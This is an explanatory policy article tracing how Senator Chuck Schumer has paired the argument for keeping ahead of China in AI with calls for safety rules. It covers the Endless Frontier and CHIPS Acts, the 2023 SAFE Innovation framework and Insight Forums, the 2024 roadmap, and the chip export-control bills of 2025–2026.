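# Chuck Schumer's Case for Leading China in Artificial Intelligence

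## How did competition with China enter Schumer's technology policy?

Chuck Schumer of New York has led the Democrats in the United States Senate since 2017. He was majority leader from January 2021 to January 2025, when he could decide which bills came to a vote, and has been minority leader since. Since 2020 he has argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 he added that America should write the rules for the technology before the Chinese Communist Party, which governs China, can.

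Schumer wants the United States to win the AI contest with China and to have safety rules as well. He usually calls these rules guardrails, meaning legal or technical limits on how people build and use AI. This combination matters to the safety community, the researchers, organisations and writers whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. Many of them distrust race framing, which presents AI policy mainly as a contest with China that the United States must win, because they expect governments in a race to put off safety rules.

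Talk of a race with China combines two claims. One is that America needs a capability lead, which means having more powerful AI systems than China and more of the chips that run them. The other is that if the United States does not set the norms for AI, the Chinese Communist Party will. A country can set rules without having a capability lead, and vice versa. The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024 although American companies made most of the frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), while the United States had no comparable federal statute. The two claims also lead to different bills. A senator who wants to set the rules has to write a bill that regulates AI. One who wants a capability lead will ask for research money and chip factories, and perhaps for export controls, which forbid or license the sale abroad of sensitive goods such as advanced chips.

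Between 2020 and 2022 Schumer legislated almost entirely for the capability lead.

### From trade to technology

Schumer came to the subject through trade. In a February 2021 floor speech, published as *China* in the Congressional Record (2021), he recalled touring New York in his first years as a senator and seeing whole industries fail under what he considered unfair Chinese competition and a manipulated currency. He also complained of the theft of American intellectual property by hacking, forced transfers of technology and the dumping of cheap goods. His newer complaint was that Beijing was using these policies to try to take the "pole position" in every leading technology of the century. He explained that by "China" he meant the government and the Communist Party, and that Americans "have nothing against the Chinese people".

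In those remarks, Schumer named semiconductors and 5G, the next generation of mobile networks, but did not mention AI. Sanger, Edmondson and colleagues (2021), in *Senate Poised to Pass Huge Industrial Policy Bill to Counter China*, described him as one of his party's loudest China hawks for decades. The speech supports that description, since he had been making his argument about currency and factories long before he added AI to it.

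Schumer told the committees he wanted a bill that invested in American competitiveness, drew on alliances and stopped China's predatory practices. He built the bill around a proposal he had drafted the year before with Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana.

### The Endless Frontier Act

That proposal, the Endless Frontier Act, took its name from a 1945 report to President Truman by Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office. Bush's report helped bring about the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities. Schumer and Young introduced their bill on 21 May 2020, according to a summary by the Association of American Universities (AAU), and Representatives Ro Khanna, a Democrat, and Mike Gallagher, a Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House the next day. The bill would have given the foundation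 a new technology directorate with $100 billion to spend over five years, at a time when the foundation's entire budget was about $8.5 billion a year. Schumer and Young also wanted to rename the agency the National Science and Technology Foundation, as Ambrose (2020) reported in *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology*.

The bill did not pass in 2020, when Schumer was minority leader. He and the same three partners reintroduced it in April 2021, as announced in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer, Senator Young, And Representatives Khanna And Gallagher Introduce Endless Frontier Act*. The Technology and Innovation Directorate would still get $100 billion over five years for research, for turning results into products, and for education and training. It would work in ten "key technology focus areas", including AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, biotechnology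 and advanced energy, but the sponsors gave no separate figure for AI. A further $10 billion would go through the Commerce Department to at least ten regional technology hubs, so that places outside the established centres could build industries on the research. The bill also included smaller sums for manufacturing institutes and a new programme to monitor supply chains.

Schumer denied that his bill was industrial policy, the practice of steering public money to favoured industries. "Industrial policy means we're going to pick Ford and give them money," he told Sanger and colleagues. He said the bill would fund research in fields such as quantum computing and AI and leave private firms to use the knowledge to create jobs.

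### How Schumer used China in the speeches of 2021

The bill reached the Senate floor in mid-May 2021. In remarks on May 17, Schumer turned from jobs to national security, warning that without investment in research, the world could be one where "the Chinese Communist Party determines the rules" (Congressional Record, 2021). He was using the rule-setting argument to support science funding two years before his SAFE Innovation speech of June 2023, in which he asked Congress to legislate on AI itself.

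Schumer linked the two claims more openly in a remark from a news report that CIMPLE reposted. He said that whoever harnesses technologies like AI and quantum computing "will shape the world in their image", and asked whether that image should be democratic or the authoritarian one that President Xi Jinping would like to impose. On this view, a country gains influence over norms by being first. The firms and countries that build a technology do usually have a large say in its technical standards. But a country could be first and still have no law on what an AI system may do, and Schumer did not say in these speeches what the standards should require.

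Schumer sometimes argued for the Endless Frontier Act without naming China. On the morning of 18 May, according to the Congressional Record (2021), he said that "other countries" were spending more than America and that millions of good jobs would go "poof" if the United States stopped leading in science. He did name China later that day, in a speech the Record titles *Endless Frontier Act*. He said that America had invented the semiconductor but now made fewer than 12 per cent of the world's chips, and that this share would fall to 6 per cent if the bill failed. Other countries, "notably, China", would then lead in chips and in the many industries that depend on them, he said.

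By June Schumer's tone was sharper. In a speech that Sanger and colleagues quoted, he said authoritarian governments "smell blood in the water" because they thought quarrelling democracies could not invest the way a centralised state can. He returned to the point just before the final vote on 8 June, in the debate printed as *Endless Frontier Act* in the Congressional Record (2021), saying these governments believed they could remake the world on their own model by getting to emerging technologies first. He argued that passing the bill would prove them wrong. This was a shrewd argument to put to a divided chamber, because it presented a vote for the bill as evidence that democracy works.

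### The bill grows, and passes

Schumer had the votes from early on. The Commerce Committee approved the Endless Frontier Act by 24 to 4, according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Statement After Senate Commerce Committee Advances The Endless Frontier Act*, and the full Senate agreed to take it up by 86 to 11. The committee had already softened the original design. In a speech on the committee's version, transcribed by Vote Smart, the promise to protect the National Science Foundation's basic research and raise its funding comes before the new directorate.

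On 18 May Schumer replaced the text with a much larger one, the US Innovation and Competition Act. It kept the Endless Frontier Act and added the work of half a dozen committees. The Foreign Relations Committee contributed the Strategic Competition Act, on alliances and China's trade practices, which it had passed by 21 to 1. The Banking Committee contributed sanctions, and the Homeland Security Committee contributed provisions on AI, cyber security and buying American goods. The largest addition was $52 billion for semiconductor manufacturing. The bill also included $1.5 billion for telecommunications, to help American firms in "the race for 5G", according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Files Bipartisan U.S. Innovation And Competition Act Of 2021*.

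The Senate passed the bill on 8 June 2021 by 68 to 32. The news report *US Senate passes sweeping bill to address China tech threat* (2021) put the research and technology provisions at about $190 billion, with $54 billion more for chips and telecommunications. Most of the research total was authorisation, which permits Congress to spend up to a limit but leaves the spending itself to later budgets. The chip money was an emergency appropriation, which the government could pay out.

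That day, opponents attacked the bill's cost. Rick Scott of Florida raised a budget objection, which the Senate waived 72 to 28, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a package of 42 amendments, saying there was "nothing conservative about this bill". John Cornyn of Texas supported the chip subsidies but fought over wage rules for building the factories. Nobody in that debate asked what the AI research would produce or whether it might be dangerous.

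The better criticism from outside the Senate concerned the bill's method. Sanger and colleagues noted how closely its projects resembled Made in China 2025, Beijing's programme of state spending on technologies in which it wants to be self-sufficient. Sage Chandler, of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, found it ironic that Washington would punish China for its industrial policies "and then start to copy exactly what they're doing". Scott Lincicome, of the libertarian Cato Institute, expected lobbyists for giant companies to exploit the subsidies. Schumer's distinction between funding research and backing companies fairly described the Endless Frontier Act as he first drafted it, but it fits the enlarged bill badly, since the $52 billion subsidised one industry.

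The morning after the vote, Schumer called the Endless Frontier Act the "kernel" of what the Senate had passed and listed "outcompeting our adversaries, especially the Chinese Communist Party" among its purposes (*U.S. Competition and Innovation Act*, 2021).

### What became law

The House wrote its own version, and more than a year of bargaining followed. In July 2022 Congress settled on a smaller package, the CHIPS and Science Act, which passed the Senate by 64 to 33 and the House by 243 to 187. President Biden signed it on 9 August. The Washington Times (2023) described the part that came from Schumer's bill as "a modified version", which understates how much it had changed.

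The chip funding that Schumer added in May 2021 fared far better than the research programme he had started with. Congress provided $52.7 billion for chips and added a 25 per cent tax credit for new chip plants. The science foundation got its technology directorate, but the Act authorised only about $20 billion for it over five years, compared with Schumer's $100 billion, and later Congresses gave the foundation much less than the Act allowed. The Act also authorised the $10 billion for regional hubs and kept AI among the ten technology areas. Congress dropped most of the foreign policy and sanctions chapters.

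The Act contained protections against China, which officials called guardrails. Chip makers that took the subsidies had to agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years.

In May 2023, Schumer directed Senate Democrats to prepare another China bill. He told reporters that Xi would not stop his campaign to rival America and added, "We cannot stop either."

### The complaint about AI safeguards

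In 2021, Schumer's enlarged bill included provisions for research security, the effort to keep foreign governments from obtaining American research, but some critics wanted more. The National Association of Scholars favoured more money for science but objected, in Acevedo's *Rubio Moves to Confront China, Senate Votes "Nay"*, when the Senate turned down proposals by Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, to confront China more directly. This debate concerned AI as an asset that a rival might steal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy organisation in Washington, was one of the few groups to raise the separate question of whether the systems themselves might do harm.

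In *Schumer Bill Would Dramatically Increase AI Funding but Fails to Propose AI Safeguards* (28 May 2021), EPIC objected that the bill put $53 billion into technology and AI but left out critical safeguards for the federal government's own use of AI. The figure is misleading because very little of it can have been for AI research. It is close to the sum of the $52 billion for chips and the $1.5 billion for telecommunications, and the money for AI research was in the science foundation's authorisations.

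The charge about safeguards is stronger, though the headline overstates it. One section, the Advancing American AI Act, dealt with how AI systems behave. By EPIC's own account, it required the White House budget office to make sure that federal contracts for AI addressed "privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties", and it required each agency to list its AI systems and publish the list when "practicable". EPIC acknowledged that this would improve transparency a little, but objected that the section lacked binding limits on federal use of AI and real protection for people harmed by a government system. Both objections are sound. An agency could include the required clause in a contract, publish its list and still use a system that wrongly denied people benefits. Congress left the section out of the CHIPS and Science Act and passed it in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill.

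These provisions covered AI that the government buys or runs. They did not require companies to test powerful models before releasing them. EPIC did not ask for such a requirement because its concern was with biased, invasive or unreliable systems. EPIC also observed that much of the bill followed the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created. EPIC had earlier urged the commission to propose substantive limits on AI.

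The record from 2021 is too thin to prove that talk of a race with China pushed safety out of the bill. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to most legislators' attention, was still eighteen months away. Nobody had put a serious proposal to regulate frontier models before the Senate, so Schumer had none to give up.

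## Why did Schumer say America must write the rules for AI first?

In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images on request. According to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, issued the same week, Schumer regarded the draft as a "wake-up call" and did not want China to lead on innovation or "write the rules of the road".

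Schumer's plan at that point required companies to let independent experts test an AI system before releasing or updating it, and to let users see the results. He was also still considering industrial policy, and said the CHIPS and Science Act could be the model for securing American supremacy in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schumer Says Congress May Give Support — and Guardrails — for AI* (2023).

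### The speech of 21 June 2023

Schumer made the full case two months later at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a national security think tank in Washington. *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework* contains his outline for AI law, in which SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability.

Under security, Schumer wanted guardrails to stop foreign adversaries and domestic criminal groups from misusing American advances in AI. He spent longer on the security of workers, comparing AI with globalisation, which he said had eliminated tens of millions of jobs while Congress was slow to help. Accountability covered harms by companies, such as tracking children, exploiting people with addictions, biased hiring and using artists' work without payment. Foundations meant democracy, especially elections. He also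 proposed to require explainability, meaning that a user could ask why a system gave one answer and not another and get a reply in simple terms, though companies did not yet know how to build this. Schumer thought it might be the hardest problem, because even experts do not always know why these systems produce the answers they do.

He put innovation above all four, calling it the "north star". Much of his case for safety also depended on innovation. If people thought AI was unsafe, he said, their distrust would "stifle or even halt innovation altogether". He also described the harms as bad in themselves, especially lost jobs and corrupted elections. But a senator who values guardrails because they maintain public trust has less reason to insist on one the public has never heard of, such as a test for whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

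Schumer named China once in the prepared speech, in the section on foundations. He said that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game", and that democracy could then decline steeply. Elsewhere he spoke of "adversaries", who might misuse American AI, interfere in elections or profit from American companies' secrets. China is more prominent in the one-page summary released with the speech. Its introduction says that the United States must lead in innovation and write the rules, not leave the standards to adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party. The summary also lists stopping the Chinese government from writing the rules as one of the aims under foundations.

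### Testing the rule-setting argument

Put together from the speech and the summary, the argument runs like this:

1. AI will arrive whatever the United States does.
2. The country that leads in AI will set the norms for its use.
3. Norms set by the Chinese Communist Party would damage democracy.
4. So the United States must stay ahead, and it must also legislate.

Schumer's opening premise was that the AI revolution "is going to happen, with us or without us". This was a fair claim about AI in general, since laboratories in several countries were working on it. It was less true of the pace, because Chinese developers learned from the leading American companies, which gave the United States some control over how fast they moved. *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* (Hannas and Chang, 2023) gives the example of Yi, a Chinese model whose makers used the architecture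 of Meta's Llama. Hannas and Chang are China specialists at Georgetown University and are not sympathetic to Beijing.

Schumer also said he knew of no case in history when people had mastered an innovation "only for us to turn back", but there are such cases. Governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, and the United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has worked for years on how people can keep control of AI, cited chlorofluorocarbons when he told senators that countries should be able to agree on AI (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023).

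The weakest premise is that leading in AI gives a country power over other countries' rules. When the moderator asked about foreign laws, Schumer argued that no existing proposal had captured the world's imagination and that if the American one was good enough, "the rest of the world will follow" (CSIS transcript, 2023). He also said that the United States was the largest economy and the leader in innovation and ideas, and that most countries would like to see one system.

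This answer treats several kinds of influence as one. A large market can spread its rules because foreign companies must follow them to sell there, and may find it cheaper to build one product for everybody. That requires a law, not a lead in capability. Having the best models brings other kinds of influence. American companies choose the default settings of products that people use abroad, and the government can block chip exports. But none of this obliges a foreign parliament to copy an American statute, and none existed for it to copy in 2023.

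Later events count against the premise. Schumer was right that others would set norms if America did not, but the most influential of them were in Europe. The European Union went ahead with its AI law, and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights body, adopted the first international treaty on AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that almost 50 countries support the treaty. China finished its rules for generative AI in the summer of 2023, well before the EU law or the treaty, but democratic governments did not adopt them.

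It is easier to agree that the Communist Party's norms are bad for democracy. China's draft rules required generated content to reflect "core socialist values". At CSIS, Schumer gave the example of facial recognition, which he supposed President Xi "and a few others" could simply order. He did not explain how such norms would reach Americans. Chinese firms might export surveillance systems, or chatbots that avoid subjects the party dislikes, and either could do real damage in countries that bought them. But the danger to democracy that Schumer called "more immediate" was that American campaigns would circulate fabricated images of their opponents. Congress could forbid that no matter which country had the better models.

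Schumer's argument makes a good case for legislating, because a country without rules has nothing to offer as a model. Its case for staying ahead of China is weaker, because it depends on the doubtful link between capability and norms. In practice, Schumer often used the argument to support staying ahead. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, from October 2023, he reported experts' warnings that if China gained the lead it would set "authoritarian, not democratic values", and he concluded that "this investment in AI must be done". He asked for guardrails in the same speech, but he justified them by job losses and bias and mentioned China only in the passage about money. The next day, according to The Hill's *Schumer* (2023), he said that America's lead was narrowing and, on the limits of executive orders, that "the only real answer is legislative".

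### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

Schumer made a good argument for binding rules that has nothing to do with China. He said companies may not adopt guardrails on their own, "certainly not if their competitors won't be forced to do ...". A company that pays for long safety tests while its rivals skip them will fall behind, so the law has to bind all of them.

Schumer saw competition between American companies as a reason to regulate AI, but when he discussed explainability, he cited foreign adversaries as a reason for restraint. He said that forcing companies to reveal their algorithms would stifle innovation and "empower our adversaries to use them for ill".

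These positions are partly compatible. A regulator can inspect what a company never publishes, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drug makers' trade secrets, and Schumer still wanted to require companies to explain their systems' answers to users. But he gave no test for deciding when the danger from abroad outweighs the need for rules that bind everyone at home. Without one, a company that dislikes a rule can nearly always object that the rule would help China.

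Schumer also warned that without explainability, "we may not be able to move forward". Yet he closed by rejecting the view of those who fear AI's power and want to turn back, and urged his audience to "forge ahead". He did not say what Congress should do if companies kept building more powerful systems that nobody could explain, a question many in the safety community would have put first.

### What the AI Insight Forums heard about China

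Schumer thought ordinary hearings, in which each senator gets five minutes for questions, were too slow for AI. Instead, he held nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, with Senators Todd Young, Mike Rounds (a South Dakota Republican) and Martin Heinrich (a New Mexico Democrat). More than 150 experts took part. The heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the first session, along with union and civil rights leaders. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer said that government must require safeguards and that China was "investing huge resources to get ahead".

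The last two forums both took place on 6 December, and the morning session dealt with "doomsday scenarios". According to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), Schumer began by asking the seventeen participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. In his prepared opening, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer, 2023), he also applied his point about companies to countries. If America put guardrails in place to slow AGI, he asked, "will other countries do the same?"

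The written statements offered Schumer several answers. Hannas and Chang thought that letting China move first would be as dangerous as the safety problem. They also said that China could win without the best models because it excels at putting AI to use, which weakens any strategy that relies entirely on a capability lead. They mainly complained that Washington did not know how fast China was moving and so could not judge how cautious to be. They asked for a national centre to follow Chinese research through published sources, partly so that America would "not run faster than needed".

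Russell was more hopeful, arguing that agreement should be possible because every state wants AI to stay under human control. He is probably right that states share this interest, but that does not guarantee a deal. American companies also share an interest in avoiding disaster, yet Schumer did not trust them to act on it without a law. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, called for international agreements to harmonise safety rules and suggested excluding from the AI supply chain any country that refused to sign. He warned that until researchers made progress on control, "we must not precipitate an AI race".

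*Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) gave the fullest plan for turning an American lead into rules for other countries. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects smarter-than-human AI to cause human extinction unless researchers first learn to control it. He wanted the United States to use its lead to build a coalition of countries that would agree not to build such systems until scientists agreed it was safe. Export controls would keep advanced chips from countries outside the coalition, and a registry would track where the chips were. The plan explains how being ahead could constrain other countries, which Schumer's argument did not. But it would also restrict the coalition's own members, including the United States, while Schumer had told his CSIS audience to press on.

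In the list of agreed points in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) called for enforced guardrails to prevent "a race to the bottom by unscrupulous companies". He also wanted research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, to happen quickly and in America. He did not return to his question about other countries.

The afternoon forum covered national security. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks*, Schumer (2023) told participants that only China was investing in AI on the American scale and that no discussion of AI for national security could ignore the competition. Miller thought this was perhaps the least balanced of the nine forums. Of the 21 participants, two came from civil liberties groups, one from a union, and most of the rest from technology and defence. Schumer put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt and most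 of the industry representatives asked for more government money, and the participants spent little time discussing the risks of military AI. Matthew Biggs, the union president, objected to "throwing billions of dollars out the window" on something nobody was sure about.

In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*, Schumer (2023) said there was consensus that America's lead was valuable, that keeping it would take "robust investments", and that only China could compete. It was Young who brought up other countries' rules. According to FedScoop's *With AI development, Schumer says U.S. needs to hold competitive edge*, he told reporters that once America had its own rules, its diplomats would have to "harmonize regulations" with allies.

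Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to closed meetings as early as June 2023, writing to Schumer that Congress should work in the open and put on record whatever risks senators had found. They now argue that secrecy also helped cause the legislation to fail, because neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or the need to act. Their complaint about the record is fair, since Schumer's office published written statements and short summaries, but nobody outside the room could check what executives told senators. Their claim about the legislation is harder to accept, because Congress had held public hearings on data privacy for years without passing a general privacy law.

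### What the 2024 roadmap asked for

In May 2024 the four senators, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The 31-page roadmap was a list of subjects on which they thought Senate committees could agree, not a bill.

The senators' largest request in the roadmap was for federal spending on non-defence AI innovation to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, with an emergency appropriation to close the gap. That was more than three times the National Science Foundation's whole budget. The figure came from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired. The commission had proposed spending $8 billion in 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026. According to the roadmap, everyone at the forum on innovation agreed that the government should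 spend at least that much. Those present included Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director.

China appears in the roadmap in scattered places:

- The senators wanted a federal framework for self-driving vehicles, which they called particularly critical because the Chinese Communist Party was racing ahead and trying to "shape the vision of this technology".
- They asked committees to consider banning AI for social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour, and contrasted this with the party's use of it.
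- They wanted to deal with AI's growing demand for energy so that America could stay competitive with China.
- On digital trade, they warned against leaving a "policy vacuum that China and Russia will fill".

The rule-setting argument appears in the summary of the national security forum. Participants said the Defense Department needed enough access to AI to keep adversaries from writing the rules. That may be a good reason for the department to buy AI software, but buying it doesn't oblige other countries to follow American rules.

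The senators were cautious about export controls. They wanted more staff and better computers for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls. They asked committees to look into new powers for the bureau, including security mechanisms built into advanced chips. They also wanted a framework for deciding "when, or if" controls should apply to AI systems themselves, and another for deciding when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons data.

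The passages on severe risk are similar. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that failed standards set by the industry itself. They favoured rules based on what a system can do, provided the rules protected proprietary information and allowed innovation to continue. They asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then develop a policy. They also supported funding for the new US AI Safety Institute and for work on AI-assisted biological and chemical threats.

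The change since April 2023 is clearest on testing. Schumer's plan at the time required companies to let outside experts test their systems before release. Thirteen months later, he and his colleagues asked committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" for such testing.

When the roadmap called for binding law, it was usually on subjects other than frontier models. The senators supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and asked for legislation on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They suggested legislation to protect children online and, "if necessary", requirements for testing and transparency in high-risk uses of AI. They also referred favourably to six pending bills by number, which dealt with shared computing for researchers, prize competitions (in two bills), small business loans, labour statistics and a study of gaps in financial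 regulation. None of the six would have limited what a developer could build or release. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* accurately found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails".

### What Congress enacted

Congress enacted very little of the roadmap. It did not pass the emergency appropriation while Schumer was majority leader. Hickok and Rotenberg recount the failure of bipartisan bills to curb deceptive AI in elections, make political advertising more open, set safeguards for high-risk systems and protect personal data. Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for walking away from negotiations. He did need Republican support, since most bills require sixty votes in the Senate and Republicans controlled the House. In July 2024 the Senate passed a bill on children's online safety and privacy by 91 to 3, but the House never voted on it.

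One of the roadmap's smaller items became law after Schumer lost the majority. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. The roadmap had supported "consideration of legislation" on the subject, in a passage that did not mention China.

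## How does Schumer combine a lead over China with safety rules?

Schumer wants to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, and he wants Congress to regulate AI at home. The two goals fit together because if Chinese companies are short of chips, American companies can spend longer testing their models and still stay ahead. Schumer implies this more than he spells it out. He developed the part about chips in 2025 and 2026, mostly by attacking President Trump.

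### From DeepSeek to the Beijing summit

That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems in mathematics and programming, apparently at a much lower cost. Schumer told the Senate that the release was jarring, but minor compared with China reaching AGI first.

DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips designed to stay just within American export limits. This could mean that the limits had failed or that they had been too loose, and Schumer came to favour tighter ones.

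In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 to China. The H200 was a generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's best line, but was still powerful enough to train large models. Schumer attacked the decision the next day in a speech that Senate Democrats published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Donald Trump's Reckless Decision*. He said that China would use the chips to train AI models and strengthen its military, and that the money Nvidia and the government stood to make was not worth the danger. His best evidence was a warning from Trump's own Justice Department, which had just acted against a chip-smuggling ring, that "the country that controls these chips will control AI technology". Schumer did not mention guardrails in the speech.

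Schumer returned to the subject when Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Before the meeting, he warned in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* that Trump might give way on chips, AI and Taiwan for the prospect of $1 trillion in Chinese investment. Afterwards, he complained in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Calling Out Trump* that Trump had "neglected to safeguard America's lead in the AI and semiconductor race". He did not ask Trump to discuss AI safety with Xi in either speech.

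### How the MATCH Act would work

If China cannot buy advanced chips, it can try to make them. Schumer's main bill on the subject, the MATCH Act, is meant to stop China from buying the machines it would need to do so. He introduced it with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and two Republicans, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska and Jim Risch of Idaho.

In Senate Democrats' release *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the sponsors identify two gaps in the current controls on chip-making equipment. Many of the rules apply to named Chinese companies, which can evade them by buying through front companies. Dutch and Japanese firms can also sell or repair some tools that their American rivals cannot. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, says in the same release that chip-making equipment is the Netherlands' largest export to China and Japan's second largest.

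The bill would close the gaps in this order:

1. The Commerce Department lists "chokepoint" equipment, meaning tools that China cannot make for itself. The list has to include immersion lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon with deep ultraviolet light, and cryogenic etching tools, which carve circuits at very low temperatures.
2. The United States bans sales of this equipment to any buyer in China. It also restricts exports, repairs and technical support to every plant belonging to five Chinese chip makers, including Huawei and SMIC.
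3. American diplomats ask allied governments to adopt matching controls. Allies have 150 days to show progress, and the administration can grant a waiver if the talks need longer.
4. If an ally makes no progress, the Commerce Department applies American controls to that country's companies. It does so through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American software, technology or components.

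The last step could require ASML, the Dutch maker of the lithography machines, to get American permission before shipping one from the Netherlands to China.

In 2023 Schumer expected other countries to copy a good American law. The MATCH Act gives the United States leverage that his earlier argument lacked, because those countries' toolmakers depend on American technology. But that leverage only covers who may buy the toolmakers' machines, not how an AI system may behave.

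### The other two chip bills

Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act deals with chips that have already left the United States. As introduced, it would require a tracking mechanism on advanced chips and make exporters tell the government if a chip went astray or someone tampered with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill by 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

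The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the Indiana Republican Jim Banks has championed in the Senate, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also targets Chinese companies that rent time on such chips in foreign data centres. Faisal (2026) reports these terms in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. The government could still license the H200 case by case unless Congress objected, so the bill would not by itself reverse the decision that Schumer denounced in December 2025.

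All three bills are due to go into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, and Senate Republicans agreed to put the chip measures in the Senate version. The Senate then postponed the bill until after the November elections.

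A scandal that month increased support for the measures. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned over what Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) describes as an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that the allegations were likely to help the bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The sponsors had needed only his approval to add the measures to the final text.

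By then, negotiators had weakened two of the bills. The original MATCH Act would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but the revised version would allow it with American permission. The other bill would now let the Commerce Department accept inventory checks instead of location tracking. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not published the combined defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as much as 65 per cent.

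### September 2026

In September Schumer brought the two halves of his policy together. On the 14th he asked the administration to give all senators a classified briefing. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) lists his three questions:

- How does the administration test frontier models before companies deploy them, and how does it assess severe risks? Schumer said that it had not published its testing framework.
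- What is it doing to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China?
- How will it protect hospitals, power grids, water systems, elections and other services from cyberattacks that use AI?

Schumer said innovation needed "serious guardrails that earn the trust of the American public", and that Congress might have to act if the administration did not. He did not propose a bill on testing.

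Later that week, in a floor speech, Schumer called export restrictions the strongest tool for slowing China's AI development and urged Trump to treat them as non-negotiable when Xi visited Washington. He also said Congress should pursue export limits and domestic safeguards together (*Schumer urges Trump to block advanced AI chip sales to China*, 2026). The administration held that the United States needed looser regulation to compete. Schumer rejected the idea that safety rules would necessarily make American companies lose their lead, and warned that a major AI failure could destroy public trust and eventually damage American leadership.

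On 23 September, during Xi's visit, he held a news conference with Kim and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, to demand votes on the chip bills. He dropped the careful balance of the floor speech, saying, "Trump is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race."

Schumer made part of this argument in 2023, when he launched the SAFE Innovation Framework and said that distrust could halt innovation. In 2026 he added that China would benefit if that happened. By this reasoning, America would lose its lead over China after a disaster, as well as the benefits of the technology, so a senator who cares only about beating China has a reason to vote for safety rules.

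The history of nuclear power gives this claim some support. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities all but stopped ordering reactors, and China now builds far more of them than the United States does. Orders had been falling before the accident, though, so distrust was only part of the cause. The argument also holds only if safety rules would reduce the lead less than a disaster would, and Schumer has not estimated either effect.

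Schumer has also changed how he responds to adversaries. In 2023 he cited them as a reason not to make companies reveal their algorithms, and the 2024 roadmap was cautious about new export controls. By 2026 he was answering the threat from China mainly by restricting what China could buy, which leaves more room for rules at home. He has also almost stopped arguing about who will write the rules for AI. He did not mention it in his speeches on the H200 and the Beijing summit, where he worried about who would have the chips and dominate the world with AI.

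### Objections to the chip bills

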